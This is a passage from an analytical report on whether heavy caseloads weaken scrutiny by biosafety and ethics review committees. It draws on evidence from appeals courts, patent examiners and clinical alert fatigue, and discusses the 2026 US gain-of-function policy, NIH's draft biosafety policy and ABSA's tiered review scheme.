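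They also suggested that four is the optimal team size. Review beyond the federal minimum was most common at institutions with four staff, at 66% compared with 56% for larger teams. But only about 35 people on four-person teams answered that question, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The survey's findings on funding bear more directly on dangerous work. University respondents rated the funding for three kinds of oversight from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Oversight of select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins regulated by federal law, scored 2.87. Dual-use oversight scored 2.13, and oversight of research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic scored 1.83. Universities may have funded select agent oversight first because the law required it, while the other two kinds were conditions of federal funding. This would leave the rarest and potentially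 worst cases with the least support, however many routine cases there were.

### What outsiders learned from the minutes

Most of what outsiders know about the quality of biosafety committees comes from Edward Hammond's requests for their minutes. Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that opposed biological weapons. In 2004 he faxed 390 committees to ask for their minutes, which NIH rules require institutions to make available to the public.

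The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* describes a Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees at universities, institutes and companies, in which fewer than 5% provided an "adequate" level of public oversight. Hammond also filed complaints with NIH, which began investigating them.

Around this time, the government was asking committees to review dual-use research as well as containment. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005) reports that Hammond judged 218 college and university committees by their responses and concluded that institutions were ill prepared for the new role. He called a broader mandate "unsound, and potentially dangerous". The committees and the NIH office that supervised them replied that many universities had misunderstood guidelines that could be read in several ways.

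NIH's actions give some support to both sides. In May 2004 it sent committees a memo, Patterson (2004), *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*, because it had received a number of queries about how to prepare minutes and who could see them. It needed to explain the subject again in Patterson (2007), *Guidance on the Content of Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*, which suggests real confusion. But NIH also reminded institutions that it could require its advance approval for every recombinant DNA project, and it announced site visits. NIH would have had less reason to make that threat if it had seen only confusion.

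The Sunshine Project ran a second survey in 2006, asking how committees were handling the rapid growth of biodefense research. According to Labwatch (2006), the group planned to file a formal complaint against any committee that didn't answer. CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the summary of a talk at Stanford's center for international security, describes four to five years of survey data from hundreds of institutions and reports "serious ongoing problems" in how the committees worked.

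Hammond's results are good evidence that many committees neglected their public duties, but weaker evidence that they reviewed badly. A committee's records can be much better or worse than its review of a dangerous experiment. Missing minutes could also mean that a committee never met, which would be a much worse failure than overwork.

Researchers could use the minutes that institutions have had to post since June 2025 to test directly whether high caseloads dilute scrutiny, with Risk Group 3 projects as a proxy for dangerous ones. Comparing each committee's long agendas with its own short ones would remove the differences between large and small institutions. A committee might see only three such projects a year, so collecting 300 cases in a year would take about 100 committees. Redaction could be a bigger obstacle. George Mason removes sensitive information before posting its minutes,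 and committees have the most to remove when projects are most dangerous.

### How committees are supposed to notice danger

For about a decade, the government told institutions to find dual-use research mainly by checking lists. Under a 2014 policy, a project needed dual-use review if it involved one of 15 named pathogens or toxins and fell into one of seven categories of experiment. This suits a busy committee, because members can check a project in seconds, but it misses dangerous experiments on pathogens that aren't listed. The survey results suggest that many institutions knew this, since close to half of the respondents said their workplace reviewed experiments outside the policy.

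Separate rules from 2017 covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A pathogen qualified if it was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, and if an experiment made it more transmissible or virulent. HHS would review a project involving such a pathogen before funding it. Checking a list of pathogens could not determine whether a project qualified, so someone had to recognize the danger and refer the project for review.

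Institutions sent very few projects to HHS. In the 2024 survey, 64 respondents from at least 49 institutions said their workplace did research that could produce enhanced pathogens, but only three institutions had submitted such research for federal review.

The researchers offered several explanations and couldn't choose between them. Respondents may have read the definition more loosely than HHS did. The work may have had no federal money and so been exempt from the rules. Or HHS may have missed most of the research it should have seen. Twenty-three of the 64 worked at private institutions, but judging by the survey's percentages, about 15 of these were at nonprofits, which often have federal grants, so private money probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if only one in ten of the 49 institutions had federally funded work that met the definition, about five should have submitted something.

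High caseloads can't have been the problem at the federal level, because the reviewing body had submissions from only three institutions and plenty of time for each. If dangerous projects missed federal review, it was because a researcher, a committee or a funding official had already decided that they didn't qualify. Overwork could have affected those decisions, but so could a vague definition of what qualifies, or a researcher's reluctance to describe her own experiment as a pandemic risk.

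A policy issued in May 2024 combined oversight of dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. A presidential order in 2025 called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments in the meantime.

### From lists to judgment

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls in this category if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, or making it resist treatment. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The policy applies to any biological agent, so a researcher can't rule out that a project is covered by checking the pathogen's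 name.

Research that only might produce one of these outcomes is called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and the government can still fund it after review. Before applying for a grant, the researcher must state in writing whether her project falls into either category. If she thinks it may, she and a committee of at least five qualified people at her institution analyze its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering the project for funding, she and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the project from becoming the banned kind. One national body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.

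This fixes the main weakness of the lists but creates more work. An institution with federal life sciences funding must check all its proposed and ongoing life sciences research against the new definitions, including studies that no one suspects of meeting them. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) points out that the policy doesn't specify how thorough this check must be or how institutions should document it. A university could spend an hour on each study or ask researchers to tick a box, and it's unclear which the government would accept.

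The policy limits over-reporting by defining "potential" fairly narrowly. It covers only outcomes that scientists with relevant expertise would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But a researcher who fails to recognize and report dangerous work can lose her funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, while one who reports a harmless project loses only time. Like the banks in Takáts's model, researchers who fear punishment could therefore report too much.

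The national body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the statements that a project is not dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers make 40,000 such statements a year and 40 of them are wrong. A 25% audit would include 10,000 statements, about 10 of them wrong. The other 30 wrong statements would get through unless the institution or the funding agency caught them. At half an hour per statement, the audits would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time staff. At four hours each, they would take more than twenty staff. Only about one in every thousand audited statements would be wrong, and people in the search experiments missed many targets when targets were about that rare.

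The new system has no results to judge yet. The government must set up the national body by October 18, 2026, and agencies must publish guidance by November 17. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to form their own review committees, although CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance, notes that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need one. Projects that NIH flagged during a pause in June 2025 remain suspended until the system is ready, according to Cobb. The national body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Comparing that report with the number of statements and audits would show for the first time how many projects the system screened, flagged and sent up for review.

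### What explains the failures?

The best-supported explanation for missed dangers is that the rules didn't require committees to review some of the work. The NIH guidelines don't cover unmodified pathogens, the 2014 policy didn't cover pathogens outside its list, and neither applies to companies without federal money. One ABSA respondent reported that a virologist at their institution wanted closer oversight of laboratories that collect unknown viruses from wild animals and grow them in human cells. If a laboratory didn't also alter the viruses' genes, federal rules might not require committee review, and the committee would then miss the project whatever its caseload.

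Lack of expertise probably explains some failures too. Committees began by judging whether a laboratory could contain an altered microbe, and the government later asked them to judge whether someone could misuse the results, which takes different knowledge. Congress's auditors surveyed committee chairs in 1987 for GAO's *Role of Biosafety Committees*, which found that committees covered a wider range of scientific disciplines than in their early years. But in ABSA's surveys, one commenter warned against administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals, and the comment received 12 likes, more than most others. Cutting the routine caseload wouldn't help a committee if none of its members understand the dangerous project.

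There is less evidence about conflicts of interest, though the incentive is clear, since most committee members work for the institution whose grants depend on the research. An ABSA respondent complained that the same official might recruit star researchers, hand out the grant money and oversee compliance. Another wanted NIH to step in when managers suppress a biosafety officer's finding of a hazard. Both accusations are anonymous, and neither describes a case that an outsider has checked. The 2026 policy bars members of the new committees from reviewing research in which they have a conflict, but institutions still choose the members.

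Overload is plausible but has the least direct support. Several ABSA respondents said that low-risk projects take time away from risky ones. One wrote that tracking low-risk projects "detracts from focusing on higher risk research", in a comment that received 4 likes. An opposing comment, which received 10 likes, argued that safety staff would lose their power over laboratories if NIH stopped covering low-risk work, because researchers already resist basic precautions unless staff can point to a federal rule. The likes don't reliably measure members' views, and members could like both comments. ABSA itself recommended lighter review for low-risk work and full review for the rest, and NIH has since proposed its own changes in a draft policy of August 2026.

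None of these respondents described a dangerous project that their committee missed because it was busy. To show that a high caseload caused such a miss, an investigator would have to find the project, then learn how long the agenda was that day, how many other files the assigned reviewer had, and whether a reviewer with enough time would have seen the problem. Hammond's surveys recorded whether committees produced minutes, and the 2024 survey recorded how many staff they had, but none of them followed a dangerous proposal through a committee.

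## What do measured caseloads in courts, patent offices and hospitals show?

Judges and patent examiners object less often when they have less time for each case. Doctors who get more computer warnings also accept a smaller share of them, though the evidence there is weaker. The surveys of ethics boards and biosafety committees compared institutions that differ in many ways besides caseload, so they can't show how a heavier load affects any one committee. In some other screening jobs, a government decision or a promotion rule changed the load for reasons unrelated to the cases, which researchers call a natural experiment.

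### A flood of immigration appeals

In February 2002, the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases. The board that heard them sped up, and many more of the people it ruled against appealed to the federal courts of appeals. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. Their total caseloads rose by more than 40%, while the other courts got far fewer extra cases.

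Huang's *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011) examined how a surge in immigration appeals affected unrelated civil appeals, in which the loser of an ordinary lawsuit, such as a contract dispute, asks a higher court to overturn the decision. Immigration appeals go straight from the agency to the appeals courts, so the surge couldn't have changed the civil cases by crowding the trial courts first. Huang left out criminal and prisoners' cases because the law on those was changing at the same time.

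Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the trial court's decision in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates had fallen by about 4 percentage points, or about a third, relative to the other courts, where the rate stayed fairly flat.

An earlier episode in the Second Circuit supports this result. Between 1996 and 1998, judges left and the Senate didn't confirm replacements, until five of the thirteen seats were empty. Reversals fell, then recovered after four new judges arrived in 1998. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because the departures and the new appointments both raised the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, yet reversals fell after the departures and rose after the appointments.

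Only two of the eleven courts in the comparison were flooded with cases, and standard statistical methods tend to overstate certainty with so few. Fewer reversals also don't necessarily mean worse decisions. One appeals judge wrote in 1958 that the main reason his court might do better than a trial judge was that it had more time to think. If judges lose that time, accepting the trial court's decision may produce fewer errors than a rushed review. Huang leaves this question open, and his data don't identify individual judges or show how the pressure changed their decisions. A research committee has less reason to defer, because it is often checking the researcher's own judgment.

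Few people seem to have noticed the change. The number of civil appeals fell as slowly in the two flooded courts as elsewhere, so people deciding whether to appeal apparently didn't react to the worse odds. Richard Posner, an appeals judge in a different circuit, had suggested in 1996 that heavy caseloads made appeals courts more deferential to trial judges. Ten years later he wrote that the courts had coped "relatively painlessly" and that he had no impression that quality had fallen. Ethics board members who say their workload doesn't harm their reviews could be making the same mistake.

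*Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* studied the same surge and found that the Second Circuit reversed fewer cases and took longer to decide them, while judges on the Ninth Circuit dissented less. This supports Huang's finding for the Second Circuit, but it isn't independent evidence, since both studies rely on the same event. The drop in dissents may matter more for committees than the drop in reversals. Writing a dissent takes time, so a busy judge with doubts may go along with her colleagues, and a busy committee member might do the same.

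### Fewer cases for Israeli judges

Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied judges whose caseloads fell. In 2012, Israel appointed six senior registrars in two of its six magistrates' court districts, which substantially reduced the number of civil cases per judge there. The reasons for choosing those districts were unrelated to the judges' performance. Judges there then put more resources into each case, and plaintiffs won more often and recovered more of what they had claimed.

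This is the closest match to an institution's decision about whether to hire more staff. The setting is less similar, because a magistrate usually sits alone and the losing side can appeal. With only six districts, some other local change could also have affected the result. And a win for the plaintiff isn't always the right decision.

In both countries, less time for each case hurt the side that had to persuade the judge. A plaintiff has to prove her claim, and a person who appeals has to show that the trial court got something wrong. Judges who don't have time to work through an argument are more likely to leave things as they are.

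### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious. US law requires them to grant a patent unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse. The average examiner spends only 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and exchanging arguments with the applicant.

The Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application as they rise through the federal pay grades. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 has 45.1 hours, and one at grade 14 has 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the hours fall from 19.7 to 10.2.

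Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used this rule in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* to study about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications decided between 2001 and 2012. They compared each examiner with herself at different grades, so differences between strict and lenient examiners don't explain the results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners shouldn't get easier ones.

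Patent examiners granted more patents after every promotion that cut the time they were allotted per application. At grade 14, they had roughly half as much time as at grade 7. Their grant rate was 19 percentage points higher than at grade 7 in the simplest comparison, and about 10 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. Overall, the patent office granted 68% of applications.

Higher pay probably doesn't explain why grant rates rose after promotions, because examiners also get raises while they stay in the same grade, and their grant rates eventually fell during those years. In their ninth year or later at grade 14, their grant rate was over 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached it. Reduced supervision can't be the whole explanation either. The last two promotions let examiners sign off on more of their own work, which could make them more lenient, but grant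 rates also rose after earlier promotions that didn't change supervision. However, separating the effect of promotion from that of experience depends heavily on examiners who were promoted slowly, and those promoted faster may behave differently.

The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality. Examiners with fewer hours searched less for earlier inventions. They also raised fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take especially long because the examiner must combine several earlier documents. The European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application, were less likely to grant patents on inventions these examiners had approved.

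Using a different method, Shu, Tian and Zhan (2022), in *Patent quality, firm value, and investor underreaction*, similarly found that patents from busy examiners were of significantly lower quality on a broad set of measures. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Examiner Attention* (2022), a newsletter entry, they treated a sharp fall in one applicant's share price as a distraction from the examiner's other applications. This assumes that examiners pay attention to share prices, which is less certain than that a cut in their official hours affects them.

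Shu and colleagues also found that experience reduced the effect of busyness, which fits the drop in grant rates as examiners spend longer in a grade. Both results suggest that reviewers learn from seeing many cases. But they learn from the cases they have time to examine, and more cases in the same hours leave less time for each.

### Doctors with more warnings

Many doctors use software that warns them about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them about vaccines or tests. They dismiss most of these messages, and hospitals commonly blame "alert fatigue". In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for this fatigue, that doctors get too much information to pick out the useful parts and that they get used to any alert they see repeatedly.

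One study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. They received over 1.2 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about one reminder in five and almost no drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

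Suppose a doctor gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20%, or 0.6 per visit. If she got five, and the extra reminders themselves caused the drop in acceptance, she would accept about 10%, or 0.5 per visit. She would act on fewer reminders despite receiving more, as in the crying-wolf model of bank reports.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance. This is the clearest finding here that volume does no harm, but the measure is crude. A part-time doctor with a packed schedule can have fewer visits a year than a full-time doctor with time to spare, and the study did not measure time pressure. The researchers also found little sign that clinicians got used to alerts. Only one of six new reminders lost its effect after an early peak, and it was for flu vaccines, which many patients had probably already received elsewhere by late in the season.

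The study compared clinicians with each other, so those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. The researchers also couldn't tell sensible dismissals from mistakes. Doctors often have good reasons to dismiss an alert, such as knowing that a patient already takes two drugs together safely.

Earlier research is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the percentage that doctors dismissed. They also cite Embi and Leonard (2012), who found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. After one hospital stopped sending irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists dismissed 86% of the rest, down from 93%.

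The most relevant of the earlier studies is by Miller and colleagues (2011), because experts judged which dismissals were mistakes. It covered warnings about drugs that interact with warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with wrong dismissals was a higher number of unimportant alerts arriving at the same time. This pattern, in which people missed dangerous warnings when there were more harmless ones, is very close to the dilution claim. But the study was a review of past records, so it doesn't establish the cause.

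Research on other kinds of alert has mostly found negative effects. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counted 48 studies, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed, but the count doesn't show how large the effects were. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift dismissed more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10, though some of the data were self-reported. A lack of complaints doesn't show that staff are heeding alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said they felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

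### How similar are these jobs to a committee's?

The table compares these jobs with reviewing research on the points most likely to affect whether the results carry over.

| | Who decides | How often reviewers object or act | Do mistakes come to light? | Can reviewers spot important cases early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals courts | A panel of judges | They reverse 10% to 13% of civil appeals | Rarely, since the Supreme Court hears about 80 cases a year | Partly, since judges and staff choose which cases get a full hearing |
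| Patent office | One examiner, with a senior colleague checking juniors' work | 32% of applications end without a patent | Sometimes, when another country's office refuses the same invention | Seldom, since hours depend on the field and not on how doubtful the application looks |
| Clinics | One doctor or nurse | They accept about a fifth of reminders and under 1% of drug alerts | Sometimes, when a patient comes to harm | Partly, if the software marks severe warnings |
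| Research committees | A group, often led by assigned readers | They require changes to about half of full-board proposals, but serious dangers are much rarer | Seldom | Often, from the drug or microbe, unless the danger is unlabeled |

Appeals courts are the best match for review committees, since in both a group decides and seldom learns that it was wrong. Having several readers protects a committee, but less than it may seem. If less time raises each reader's chance of missing a fault from 30% to 50%, the chance that three independent readers all miss it rises from about 3% to about 13%. The group still does much better than one reader, but it misses more than four times as many faults as before. At busy ethics boards in 1995, only about three people took an active part in reviewing a typical proposal.

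These results are harder to apply to dangerous proposals because such proposals are rare. Courts and patent offices object often enough for researchers to measure a change in the rate. The comparable event at an ethics board is a request for changes, not the discovery of a serious danger. A heavy caseload could do more harm when dangerous proposals are rare, because people tend to miss rare targets even when they have time. It could also do less harm if the few dangerous proposals stand out.

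Committees also differ from patent offices in what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. A patent examiner who can't justify a refusal has to grant the patent, but an ethics board may approve a study only after finding that it meets the requirements. If boards followed this rule strictly, a heavy caseload would mostly cause delay, and the patent results would overstate the danger. In practice, approving a study is often less work than rejecting it, since a board must give written reasons for a rejection and can expect the researcher to argue.

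Committees may also be able to sort their cases better. Huang's data end just before October 2005, when the Second Circuit moved most immigration appeals to a separate track without oral argument, so they don't show the effect of this sorting.

### What the studies imply for the three claims

These studies support the dilution claim better than any measurements from research committees do. Huang's study is especially relevant because extra cases of one kind changed the outcomes of another kind. But civil appeals aren't more dangerous than immigration appeals, so the study doesn't show that the most serious cases lose the most scrutiny. The warfarin study addresses that point more directly, but its evidence is weaker.

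The effect seems fairly similar in size in courts and patent offices. If every appeal took equally long, a 40% rise in cases would cut the time for each by about 30%, and the two courts lost 31% to 38% of their reversals. If patent examiners at grade 14 refuse 28% of applications, a little less than the overall average, they would have refused 38% to 47% with the longer hours per application given at grade 7. That means halving their hours removed between a quarter and two-fifths of refusals. Roughly, reviewers who lose a third to a half of their time per case raise about a third fewer objections. Huang warns that another surge might not have the same effect, since cases differ in difficulty and courts absorb extra work in different ways.

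The evidence that reviewers approve by habit is weaker. Patent examiners became stricter the longer they stayed in a grade, and clinicians didn't generally tire of new reminders, although those trial-recruitment alerts did lose their effect. More approvals seem to come from a lack of time, which an institution can fix by hiring. Most of these studies didn't measure delay. The Second Circuit took longer during the surge, as queueing theory would predict, but it also reversed fewer cases, so delay and weaker scrutiny can occur together.

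In the 1995 survey of ethics boards, busy and quiet boards did not differ significantly in how often their concerns led to changes, which seems to conflict with these estimates. If boards behaved like courts and patent examiners, the busy ones should have asked for noticeably fewer changes. The reason may be that busy boards keep correcting consent forms but miss faults that take longer to find, just as patent examiners under pressure cut back on obviousness objections, which take the longest to work out.

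## Does sorting proposals by risk before review solve the problem?

Sorting proposals by risk can give a committee more time for the dangerous ones, and judges and patent examiners objected more often when they had more time for each case. But sorting works only if institutions use the lighter review routes and whoever sorts the proposals can recognize a dangerous one from its paperwork. Ethics boards have had lighter routes since 1981, and many didn't use them. Biosafety committees may soon get a lighter route too, but the same policy would also give them more to review.

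### What the revised Common Rule changed

Most institutions have followed the revised Common Rule since January 2019, which moved some minimal-risk studies out of ordinary review and cut the work that follows approval.

Under the old rule, a survey that recorded names was exempt only if a leak couldn't hurt anyone. Under the revised rule, a psychologist who records nurses' names in a survey about stolen sleeping pills can get an exemption if a reviewer finds that she will protect their answers. This check is called limited review because the reviewer doesn't judge the rest of the study. The revised rule also exempts brief, harmless experiments, including those that mislead adults who agree beforehand to be misled.

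The revised rule no longer requires boards to review expedited studies every year, or full-board studies in which researchers are only analyzing data. A board that wants to keep reviewing such a study annually must record its reasons. A reviewer must also give written reasons for treating a study on HHS's expedited list as more than minimal risk. Excess caution now requires a little extra paperwork, which it did not before.

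The 1995 survey suggests that ending annual reviews saves little meeting time, since they took up only 13% of it. If that share also held at the busiest boards, their annual reviews took about 6.5 hours of meetings a year, and ending all of them would have given each new full-board proposal about one more minute. The revised rule ends only some annual reviews, and a chair could already handle many of those outside the meeting.

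Staff probably gain more. The busiest boards put 1.3 hours of work into each annual review, so dropping 500 reviews would save 650 hours, or about a third of one full-time employee's year.

It's harder to tell whether reviewers spent any of the saved time on risky studies. The 1995 survey and RAND's later one predate the change, so they provide only a baseline. Universities publish approval times, but these measure how long researchers wait, and would look much the same whether an office spent the saved hours on drug trials or on clearing a backlog. A board could find out by counting the substantive changes it required in full-board studies before and after January 2019.

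Earlier experience is a reason for caution, because boards have not always exempted studies that qualified. According to the National Academies, 35% of boards in 1995 said they never exempted a study, and boards most often gave eligible research an expedited review instead. By late 2002, only 9% of 47 major research universities had websites that ruled out exemptions or didn't mention them. Boards may have become more willing to exempt studies, but the websites show only university policy, not how staff apply it.

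Boards used lighter review more often when the rules named the work precisely. In 1995, 75% routinely expedited minimal-risk studies that collected hair and nail clippings, and 66% did so for dental plaque. HHS listed both by name. Only 26% did so for minimal-risk studies of drugs or devices, a much vaguer category. The National Academies concluded that detailed guidance makes boards more willing to use their discretion. But reviewers may also have doubted that a drug study could be minimal risk, no matter how clearly HHS described it.

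### What NIH proposes for biosafety committees

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on August 19, contains a draft policy that would replace the current guidelines. Committees would review biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that spread and destroy brain tissue). Research on unmodified pathogens would therefore need review, while research on modified plants would no longer be covered.

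NIH and the committee would both have to approve research on a new, emerging or animal-borne microbe that the federal biosafety manual doesn't classify. They would also both have to approve the first request to handle a Risk Group 3 or 4 microbe at a lower biosafety level than usual, and the handling below biosafety level 2 of an organism with a gene drive, an inserted element that spreads through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

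The full committee would review work with unmodified microbes from Risk Groups 3 and 4, most genetically modified organisms, the most dangerous toxins, and prions. It would also review many gene therapy trials and work with cells taken directly from tissue that might carry a hidden infection.

One member, or a few, could approve the rest. NIH (2026) lists six classes of work that committees could delegate:

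- unmodified Risk Group 2 microbes
- genetically modified Risk Group 1 microbes
- modified animals and other organisms kept at biosafety level 1
- harmless genes carried by plasmids (small loops of DNA) or by disabled viruses
- well-characterized cell lines
- toxins that aren't on the federal list of the most dangerous ones

Committees could also delegate the review of minor amendments to approved projects. The delegate could send any project to the full committee instead. They would have to report each approval to the committee when they gave it, and the committee would record it in the minutes of its next meeting. Because institutions must post their minutes, outsiders could count how many projects were approved this way and check some of the decisions.

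The draft doesn't make federal approval stricter for all research. Its list of work that needs NIH approval leaves out the drug-resistance and toxin-cloning experiments that need it now, although the list may not be meant to be complete. The July 2026 policy covers drug-resistance work only if that work could seriously harm society.

Committees could also lower the containment for Risk Group 2 work without the NIH approval they now need. Some microbiologists wanted to go further, and NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) reports a suggestion to give biosafety officers more autonomy instead of requiring federal approval for certain experiments.

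NIH is accepting comments on the draft policy until October 19, 2026, and says it may post them after reviewing them, so it's too early to know how most institutions will respond. It considered more than two hundred earlier comments while writing the draft. According to the timeline in NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026), the final policy is due in fall 2026 and would take effect six months after publication, in spring 2027 at the earliest.

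### Would dockets shrink or grow?

The wider scope would add projects, and delegation would take others out of meetings. The table shows how this might work for two hypothetical committees, each with 300 active projects, renewals every three years and a 90-minute monthly meeting, as in the earlier example. The 75% is the committee chair's estimate, passed on by an ABSA respondent, and the other inputs are guesses.

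| | Mostly low-risk work | Many pathogen laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Current projects that one member could approve | 75% | 20% |
| Newly covered projects | 60, of which 10 need the full committee | 120, of which 80 need the full committee |
| All reviews in a year, now and under the draft | 100, then 120 | 100, then 140 |
| Full-committee reviews per meeting, now and under the draft | 8.3, then 2.4 | 8.3, then 8.9 |
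| Meeting time for each, now and under the draft | 11 minutes, then 38 | 11 minutes, then 10 |

Both committees would review more projects, but only the low-risk institution would have shorter agendas. The committee with many pathogen laboratories would gain no meeting time, although it has more dangerous proposals to find. The table leaves out amendments, and delegating them would shorten both agendas somewhat. A university that already reviews pathogens and cell lines voluntarily, as Ohio State does, would have fewer projects to add and could benefit more from delegation.

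The biggest uncertainty is how the draft treats harmless bacteria. Researchers who combine DNA from these bacteria now only have to notify the committee. The draft requires approval before work with modified Risk Group 1 microbes starts. But it covers only research with a known or potential risk to human health, and it defines a biological agent as a microbe that causes human disease, which Risk Group 1 microbes don't do in healthy adults. Universities could register all of these projects or almost none, depending on how cautious they are. This work is so common that the final wording could change a committee's caseload more than any other part of the policy.

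Committees would also face a one-time surge in reviews, because the policy would apply to existing projects from the day it takes effect. A committee with 100 newly covered projects would have about six months to approve them before the work had to stop. ABSA International had asked NIH to set realistic deadlines that reflect institutions' resources.

Committees would need people to do this extra work. In NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), an advocacy group for stricter oversight of pathogen research asked that biosafety committees get resources similar to those of other institutional bodies. ABSA made nearly the same request. In the draft, NIH acknowledges that institutions will need resources and guidance, and says it will provide supplementary materials on how committees work.

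### ABSA's three tiers

ABSA International sent NIH its own scheme in March 2026, five months before the draft. Low-risk projects would need only registration or a check by the biosafety officer or someone else the committee picks. One or a few members would review moderate-risk projects, and the full committee would review high-risk ones. The table compares how particular projects would be reviewed. "Today" means under the current NIH guidelines, although many universities already require more.

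| Project | Today | NIH draft | ABSA's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a harmless marker gene into a harmless bacterium | Notification or exempt | One member may approve | Registration or a quick check |
| Infecting mice with *Salmonella* that carries an added light-producing gene | Full committee | Probably full committee | One or a few members |
| Growing unmodified *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists several drugs | Not covered | One member may approve | Full committee |
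| Growing unmodified tuberculosis bacteria | Not covered | Full committee | Full committee |
| Treating cancer patients with their own immune cells after a virus has inserted a gene into them | Full committee | Full committee | One or a few members |
| Studying fresh human tissue that might carry a virus | Not covered | Full committee | Registration or a quick check |

ABSA's scheme would free more meeting time at the institutions that need it. It would let one or a few members approve moderate-risk work with familiar microbes and infected animals, which probably fills much of the agenda at a university with many pathogen laboratories. ABSA argues that review of the cancer treatment can also be delegated because the protocols are standard. A committee that has reviewed twenty such trials knows what to look for, but NIH's draft would still send the next one to the full committee because the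 virus inserts itself into human DNA.

ABSA would be stricter about some work that NIH would let a single member approve. Its high-risk tier includes organisms that resist several drugs, experiments that spray Risk Group 2 microbes into the air, and any Risk Group 2 microbe or procedure that the institution doesn't commonly review. This last rule is a good one because it sends projects unfamiliar to the committee to more readers, even if the microbe has a low risk rating and no one has labeled the danger.

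However, each committee would write its own criteria for the moderate tier, so two universities could handle the same project differently. A committee under pressure could also widen the criteria to shorten its meetings. NIH's fixed list is harder to stretch, though terms such as "low-risk" genes and "well-characterized" cell lines still leave room for judgment.

### Should minimal-risk studies skip review altogether?

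In 2009, Scott Kim, Peter Ubel and Raymond de Vries argued in *Nature* that the Common Rule should exempt minimal-risk research, except studies that involve direct contact with people who can't give consent. They called it unethical to support a system that significantly burdens research for "virtually no counterbalancing good". They wanted participants in the exempted studies to give informal consent.

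Kim and colleagues' main example was a study of a checklist for preventing bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units. Hospitals that used the checklist prevented many deaths and saved at least $175 million. But the lead researcher's ethics board had wrongly classified the study as exempt, so the federal oversight office stopped researchers from measuring whether the checklist worked until a board reviewed the study properly, though hospitals could keep using it. They blamed the rule, which they thought the office had applied correctly.

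Ananth and Scheessele (2012), in *Exempting All Minimal-Risk Research from IRB Review*, replied that one example from hospital quality improvement can't show that review is useless for every kind of minimal-risk study. Patients arguably agree to efforts to improve their care when they accept treatment. But without review, nobody would check whether a student felt free to refuse to join an experiment run by the professor grading her work.

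They also argued that research can wrong people without physically endangering them. In the case they describe, members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and concluded that the Havasupai came from Asia, which contradicted the tribe's belief that it originated in the Grand Canyon. The tribe sued and won a settlement that included the return of its samples.

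The Havasupai case shows that a study with little physical risk can still seriously wrong its participants. It is weaker evidence that review prevents such wrongs, because the researchers had a consent form whose wording about "behavioral/medical disorders" was broad enough to cover schizophrenia. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask what the donors thought they were agreeing to. Ananth and Scheessele also admit that, in their experience, boards often don't press researchers to increase the benefits of a study that is clearly minimal risk.

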